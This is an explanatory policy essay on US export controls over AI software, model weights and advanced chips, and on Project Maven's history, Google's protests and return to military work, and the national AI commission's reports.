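The 2020 control was very narrow. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) covered programs that train a neural network to find objects in images of the earth's surface, much as Project Maven did with drone video. A program was covered only if it did four things: provide a graphical interface for picking out examples of an object; adjust those examples for scale, color and rotation; train a network on them; and find the object by matching its rotational pattern. The control would not have covered the imaginary company's photograph program or, on its wording, a geospatial program without a graphical interface.

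The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a license to export the geospatial imagery software to any country except Canada. In *A Look At New Limits on Geospatial Imagery Software Exports*, export lawyers Wolf, Emme and Monjay pointed out that this was not one of the emerging-technology controls that ECRA had called for. But BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), which extended the control, called the software an "emerging technology" in its title, which made the labels confusing. The extended control was due to lapse in January 2023 unless BIS renewed it or moved the software to a permanent entry.

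Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place* reported that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had complained that Commerce collected comments on emerging and foundational technologies without putting the law into effect. When BIS did use section 1758 in August 2022, it chose four technologies that the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control group, had already agreed to control.

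Speed may be part of the explanation. Section 1758 requires a period for public comment, but BIS put the 2020 software rule into force on the day it was published and invited comments afterwards. It could do so because another section of ECRA exempts such rules from the usual requirement to consult first.

In its interim report of November 2019, the NSCAI, Congress's AI commission, advised the government to use export controls to protect American and allied advantages in AI hardware, especially chipmaking equipment. In its final report in March 2021, it urged the government to get the Netherlands and Japan to join the United States in normally refusing China the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

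On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted chip-making equipment and finished chips. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a later revision, describes the original package as covering advanced chips, the computers that contain them and certain uses in supercomputing and chip-making. The package was a far larger intervention than any BIS had made in AI software.

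The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried again to control software in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set up worldwide licensing for chips and added a control on the weights of certain advanced models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has the file can run the model. The control covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, but exempted open-weight models for much the same reason that published code was exempt in the earlier example. In May 2025 the Trump administration said that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026 and deleted the entry for model weights.

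### Renting the chips instead

The chip controls did not tighten steadily either. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), moved some chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Four months later, BIS reminded exporters that companies headquartered in China needed licenses for advanced chips even at their sites abroad. That requirement dated from 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

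A Chinese company could still rent computing time from somebody else's data center. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule in force since 19 November 2026, requires a license to supply chips to any data center in the world that the exporter knows will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. BIS also extended its chip license requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it thought buyers there might pass chips on. American companies operating in those five countries are exempt if the exporter files reports.

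Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "large" as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a design from 2022. Separate data centers count as one if their operators link them to share the work.

Section 1758 put a process centered on the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State in the lead. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the remote access rule.

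### Did the controls work?

The chip controls have clearly hindered Chinese developers, since companies would have had much less reason to rent restricted chips in Southeast Asia if they could buy equally good ones at home. If the White House is right about how Moonshot trained Kimi K3, Chinese developers still need American chips but can get them despite the controls.

The effect on China's own chip industry is harder to judge. In October 2018, before any of these controls existed, Brown and Lim counted at least thirteen Chinese companies working on AI chips, including Huawei. So China already wanted its own chips, but the controls have given Chinese customers a stronger reason to buy them. Some commentators had already expected ZTE's near-collapse to make Beijing more determined to do without American parts.

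McGuire's estimate that China's lag has stayed fairly steady does not show whether the controls worked. Opponents can say that four years of controls failed to widen the gap, while supporters can say that China would have caught up without them. Deciding between these readings would require knowing what Chinese laboratories could have built with unlimited chips, and policy changes in 2025 and 2026 make even a rough comparison difficult.

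There is much less evidence about software. The geospatial rule covered too little to show whether broader controls could work, and BIS never enforced its rule on model weights. The case against controlling AI software still rests mainly on how easily people can copy and publish it. This is a strong argument against controlling open-weight models, but a weaker one against controlling a leading laboratory's private weights, which a rival would have to steal or buy.

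The remote-access rule is too new to have produced results. Data centers that were already selling this much computing power to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

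## Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI strategy and the AI commission

The Pentagon was struggling to get its troops to use AI software at the same time as the Commerce Department was deciding which AI software to keep from foreign buyers. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon, wanted software that could go through drone video, and a colleague paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified footage. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, who approved Project Maven in April 2017. Kraus (2026) recounts these events in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a Lawfare review of a book on Maven by the journalist Katrina Manson, who drew on hundreds of interviews.

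Maven's software marked people, vehicles and buildings in drone video, and human analysts then decided what the marked objects were and whether they mattered. In *Google Versus The Pentagon*, Tadjdeh described the goal as alerting analysts when something of interest appeared. The software did not control the drone or its weapons.

Cukor's team met Work's deadline and had algorithms running in Somalia by the end of 2017. According to Kraus, the special operations troops there found the software useless and disconnected it. They later got some use out of it with a contractor's help. During one live raid, it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed, but more than half of its detections were wrong. *Pentagon Will Expand AI Project Prompting Protests at Google* (Simonite, 2018) reported in May that Maven's algorithms were helping troops identify potential ISIS targets.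 By the end of 2018, the military was using them at more than 60 sites.

### The case for moving fast

Patrick Shanahan, Work's successor, approved a classified AI strategy in June 2018. The Pentagon issued an unclassified summary on 12 February 2019, FedScoop reported. In it, the Department of Defense argued that China and Russia were investing heavily in military AI and could erode America's advantage, and that a military that failed to adopt AI would end up with obsolete equipment and weaker alliances. Officials also expected AI to lower costs and reduce the danger to troops, and to reduce civilian deaths by giving commanders a more accurate picture of the battlefield.

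Many of the planned uses were mundane. One was to predict which parts of an F-16 fighter or a Bradley armored vehicle would fail, so that mechanics could replace them in time. The argument for better maintenance would hold even if America had no rivals. The summary also argues from rivalry with China and Russia, but it asserts this argument without giving figures for either country's spending.

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the Pentagon had set up in June 2018, was to carry out the strategy. Its staff would run a few large projects with teams from across the armed forces, help individual services with their own, and provide shared data, software tools and cloud computing, so that a program that worked in one place could spread to others. The JAIC also coordinated any AI project with a budget above $15 million. Its 2019 budget was only $90 million, according to the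 Center for Public Integrity's *Pentagon spells out its rationale for embracing artificial intelligence*. Its director, Jack Shanahan, had run Maven immediately before joining.

The Pentagon wanted a culture of "failing quickly, early, and on a small scale", which is sensible for spare parts, where a bad prediction wastes some money. But officials acknowledged that putting new technology into complex work creates "new forms of brittleness and error". They promised to write ethical principles, fund research into safer and more explainable AI, and develop better ways to test it.

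The next day, George Mason University's National Security Institute published reactions from experts including Bryson Bort, who saw a "diametric tension" between working slowly through the ethics and moving fast (NSI, 2019). That July, Lawfare's audience heard Baker interview Greg Allen of the JAIC and Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons, on *The Cyberlaw Podcast*. Baker asked whether America was losing the AI race with China, and reported that his guests thought there was still hope.

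### Errors without weapons

In a Lawfare post of 19 September 2017, Kania had argued that the debate focused too much on killer robots and too little on uncontroversial software such as Maven. She also warned that AI's errors might not stay small. AI makes mistakes that no human would make, and these are hard to predict and become more likely when a situation differs from what the designers expected.

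Her main example was the misread satellite image. In an invented version, two countries are in a standoff, and one side's program labels a row of fuel trucks as missile launchers. An analyst with hundreds of images to get through passes the label on, and commanders put their forces on alert. The other side takes the alert for preparation to attack and puts its own forces on alert. Both sides then have a real reason to be afraid, although no machine has fired anything.

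Kania also worried that a translation program could garble important intelligence, and that an enemy could feed a system false data. She conceded that AI might sometimes correct human bias, so she argued for precautions rather than for keeping AI out of intelligence work. She proposed four measures. In the invented case, *testing* outside the laboratory might have shown that the program confused trucks with launchers in snow. *Redundancy* would mean a separate check, such as a radar image or an analyst who had not seen the label. A *circuit breaker* would give both sides a way to stand down before each alert provoked another. With *explainability*, the analyst could have seen that the program was reacting to little more than a long, thin shape.

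| Kania's measure, 2017 | What the Pentagon promised, 2019 |
|---|---|
| Test for failures in open, uncontrolled settings | New testing methods; research into AI that resists hacking and deception |
| Build in several ways to check results | Research into more "resilient" AI, but no promise of a separate check |
| Create fail-safes for de-escalation | Dialogue with other militaries, and an existing directive on weapons |
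| Make systems explainable, with human control where feasible | More research funding for explainable AI; "appropriate" human judgment over force |

The Pentagon took the same dangers seriously but mostly promised research, including on the unexpected effects when two AI systems interact, which Kania had mentioned only in passing. It did not set a minimum level of reliability for software before troops relied on it, and the Center for Public Integrity noted that the summary did not precisely define when AI was safe enough to use.

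The firmest rules the Pentagon cited were in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, which requires realistic testing and human judgment for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Kania's example, a program that only labels satellite images, is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, so the directive would not obviously cover it. The directive also exempted autonomous systems for operations in cyberspace, where Kania thought the need for speed would push militaries toward more autonomy.

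The Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory board, took on the ethics work that the strategy had called for. In October 2019 it recommended that military AI be responsible, equitable, reliable, traceable and governable, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines*. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* noted that the recommendations were not binding, but Defense Secretary Mark Esper later adopted a set of principles for the department, Inside Defense reported. "Traceable" and "governable" come closest to Kania's explainability and circuit breakers. Whether the principles change anything depends on what an officer has to do before switching a system on.

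### Google leaves and comes back

Google had been working on Maven since late 2017, but most of its employees learned of the contract only in March 2018, when The Intercept and the technology site Gizmodo reported it. Google told them the contract was worth "only" $9 million. Leaks then showed that executives hoped for as much as $250 million a year.

More than 3,100 employees had signed a letter of protest by early April, according to *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018), and the number later passed 4,000. The signers believed that Google "should not be in the business of war", according to the letter's text in *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, 2018). They wanted Google to cancel the contract and promise that neither it nor its contractors would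 ever build technology for war. Their argument applied even though Maven only labeled video, because better labels could help the military choose whom to strike.

Google first defended the project as "intended to save lives", a phrase that CNAS's *Relax, Google, the Robot Army Isn’t Here Yet* (2018) described as rather grand. On 1 June it gave in and said it would let the contract expire in March 2019. It then published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and some kinds of surveillance. The Star's opinion piece *Google’s decision to ditch Project Maven is a grave error* (2018) called the withdrawal a defeat for "limiting civilian casualties in war", because Maven could make drone strikes more accurate. Later in June, Lawfare released a podcast of a Brookings panel on AI and security. Introducing it in *Artificial Intelligence and Security*, Patja (2018) warned that the technology's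 political, legal and ethical questions had to be discussed.

One member of the Maven team later made the humanitarian case in much stronger terms. In 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, an American drone strike killed ten civilians. The military had not used Maven, and the team member wrote that the ten would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the project. No one can verify this, since it depends on whether the software would have recognized the civilians and whether someone would have acted on the warning in time.

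A Google engineer who had opposed the contract complained that people who say AI will save lives "don't really specify how". Kraus thinks this is easy to answer, since software can spot civilians whom people overlook, but he thinks the overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear. If AI makes it easier to find targets, commanders may order more strikes, and a military that makes mistakes half as often but carries out three times as many strikes will make more mistakes in total.

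The protest harmed the Pentagon less than either side expected. Tadjdeh reported that current and former officials feared "disastrous effects" from Google's departure. Google's algorithms were used in Afghanistan until the contract ended, and another company then maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020. The replacement contractor also ran some of its work on Google's ordinary cloud service. Microsoft and Amazon were willing to take on military work, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, built the platform that became the Maven Smart System.

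In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, explaining that "democracies should lead in AI development" (Defense One, 2025). In 2026 it agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reported that about a thousand employees signed a letter against the deal, roughly a quarter of the number who signed in 2018, and that management did not change its decision. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists employees had used to organize.

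OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labeled it a "supply chain risk" and told defense contractors to stop using its products. Turning the Pentagon down had meant losing a contract in 2018, but by 2026 it could also mean losing other customers.

Google's agreement states that its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect those limits. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a researcher who had wanted the company to keep its commitment against killer robots wrote that nearly all of the many senior people they asked to act declined. However, Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that Google left a $100 million contest for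 voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review.

### The commission

Lawfare reported in August 2018 that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) would have fifteen members, twelve chosen by Congress and three by the executive branch. HSToday reported that the defense secretary appointed two of the three and the commerce secretary one. The commission was to consider how to advance AI for national security and defense, which tilted the inquiry toward adoption from the start, but its mandate also included the risks of military use and ethical concerns.

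Many members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had a stake in the subject. The chairman was Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and the vice chairman was Robert Work, who had approved Maven. Another member, Andy Jassy, ran Amazon's cloud business, and the commission lists him as the choice of the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. These members understood the technology and the Pentagon, but some of their companies stood to gain if the government bought more AI.

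The commission fell behind schedule almost at once. According to Lawfare's explainer, the interim report was due 180 days after the law took effect, or by 9 February 2019, but the commission did not start work until March. A slide from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2020), which the privacy group EPIC obtained through a records request, listed May 2019 for the interim report and October 2020 for the final one. The commissioners produced a four-page initial report in July 2019, the interim report in November, and the final report in March 2021.

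EPIC criticized the commission's four-page initial report. According to EPIC's *U.S. AI Commission Releases Initial Report, Priorities Ignored, Secret Meetings Continue* (2019), the commissioners mentioned neither international humanitarian law (the law of war) nor "escalation dynamics", although Congress had expressly told them to consider both. EPIC also objected that large technology firms dominated the commission and that it had met thirteen times in secret, which EPIC considered illegal.

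The omission was serious, but a four-page document from the start of an inquiry is weak evidence of what the commissioners would go on to study. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Interim Report* (2019) did discuss escalation. The commissioners warned that AI might help one country find another's hidden weapons and so tempt it to strike first, and that some countries might field systems before they were ready. They also mentioned over-reliance on AI and catastrophic interactions between systems. Kania had raised similar dangers two years earlier. The commissioners wrote much less about the law of war, and mainly called for making sure that existing rules covered AI adequately.

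The commission's main message was still that the government was too slow. The commissioners called adoption an "urgent national imperative" and wrote that failing to develop AI raised as many ethical problems as using it. By one estimate, the Defense Department had more than 600 active AI projects, but few had become established programs. Writing an application might take two weeks, getting approval for the data over six months, and getting permission to run it on an existing network up to another year. In a commentary on the report, CSET added that start-ups could not wait as long as it took to win a Pentagon contract. The commissioners also wanted more AI research and talent, closer work with allies, and export controls on chip-making equipment.

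They admitted a "tension" between fielding AI quickly and making sure it worked. Their answer was to test it repeatedly with its users, and they saw an advantage in starting early. Maven's record in Somalia partly supports them, because the troops' complaints showed the developers what was wrong. But those troops could unplug a bad program and keep working, whereas commanders in a nuclear crisis might not discover the mistake until they had acted on it.

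By March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was more confident, judging in its final report that existing Pentagon procedures could ensure that autonomous weapons were safe and lawful. It opposed a global ban but accepted that unchecked use could lead to unintended escalation. China had by then called for a ban on using such weapons, but its definition covered almost none of them.

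### Human review at speed

Maven became central to targeting after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps had been testing it for that purpose since 2020, and the project had also begun to train models on satellite images, the kind of work in Kania's example. By May 2022 the corps was frequently sending Ukraine "points of interest", a term used to avoid calling them targets. These often included a time, an elevation and a slightly imprecise location. With Maven's help, the corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day.

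Every branch of the American military now uses Maven, and NATO bought its own version in 2025. Kraus writes that in the first half of 2026 the software reportedly supported the war against Iran and the capture of Venezuela's president. The predictions that Maven would be useless or that Google's exit would cripple it were wrong. Its wide use is decent evidence that commanders find it valuable, but doesn't show how often it makes mistakes.

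A person still makes the decision when using Maven. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm "in a rapid staccato: 'Accept. Accept. Accept.'" General Chris Donahue, who commanded the corps during its early support for Ukraine, agreed that Maven was a weapons system and expected that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated". If he is right that Maven is a weapons system, it has become hard to maintain the distinction between intelligence software and weapons, on which the 2012 directive depends.

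The daily totals do not prove that anyone was careless. Even 267 points in a day is about one every five and a half minutes, and a headquarters with many analysts could check each of them properly. Rapid acceptance could also mean that the software had become very good. But good software can produce good results even when the human check does nothing. Suppose a program makes 1,000 detections, 500 of them wrong, and a reviewer catches 98 percent of the errors. Ten errors get through. If a better program makes only ten errors and the reviewer accepts everything, ten also get through.

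This would matter most when conditions changed. An enemy might learn to deceive the program, or the military might move it to a new battlefield, and the error rate could jump back to 500. A reviewer who had spent months accepting correct answers would then have to notice that they were no longer correct. Kania's redundancy would help more here than a second click on the same screen, because an independent source of information does not depend on the reviewer's alertness. Reviewing detections also cannot reveal what the program has missed. If it fails to mark a family standing beside a truck, the person approving the truck may have no reason to look for them.

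To find out whether human review still works, outsiders would need to know how often reviewers reject Maven's detections and how many of the detections they accept are wrong. But when The Intercept (2019) requested documents on Maven under the Freedom of Information Act, the Pentagon withheld all of them, citing a law that protects information about the security of critical infrastructure.
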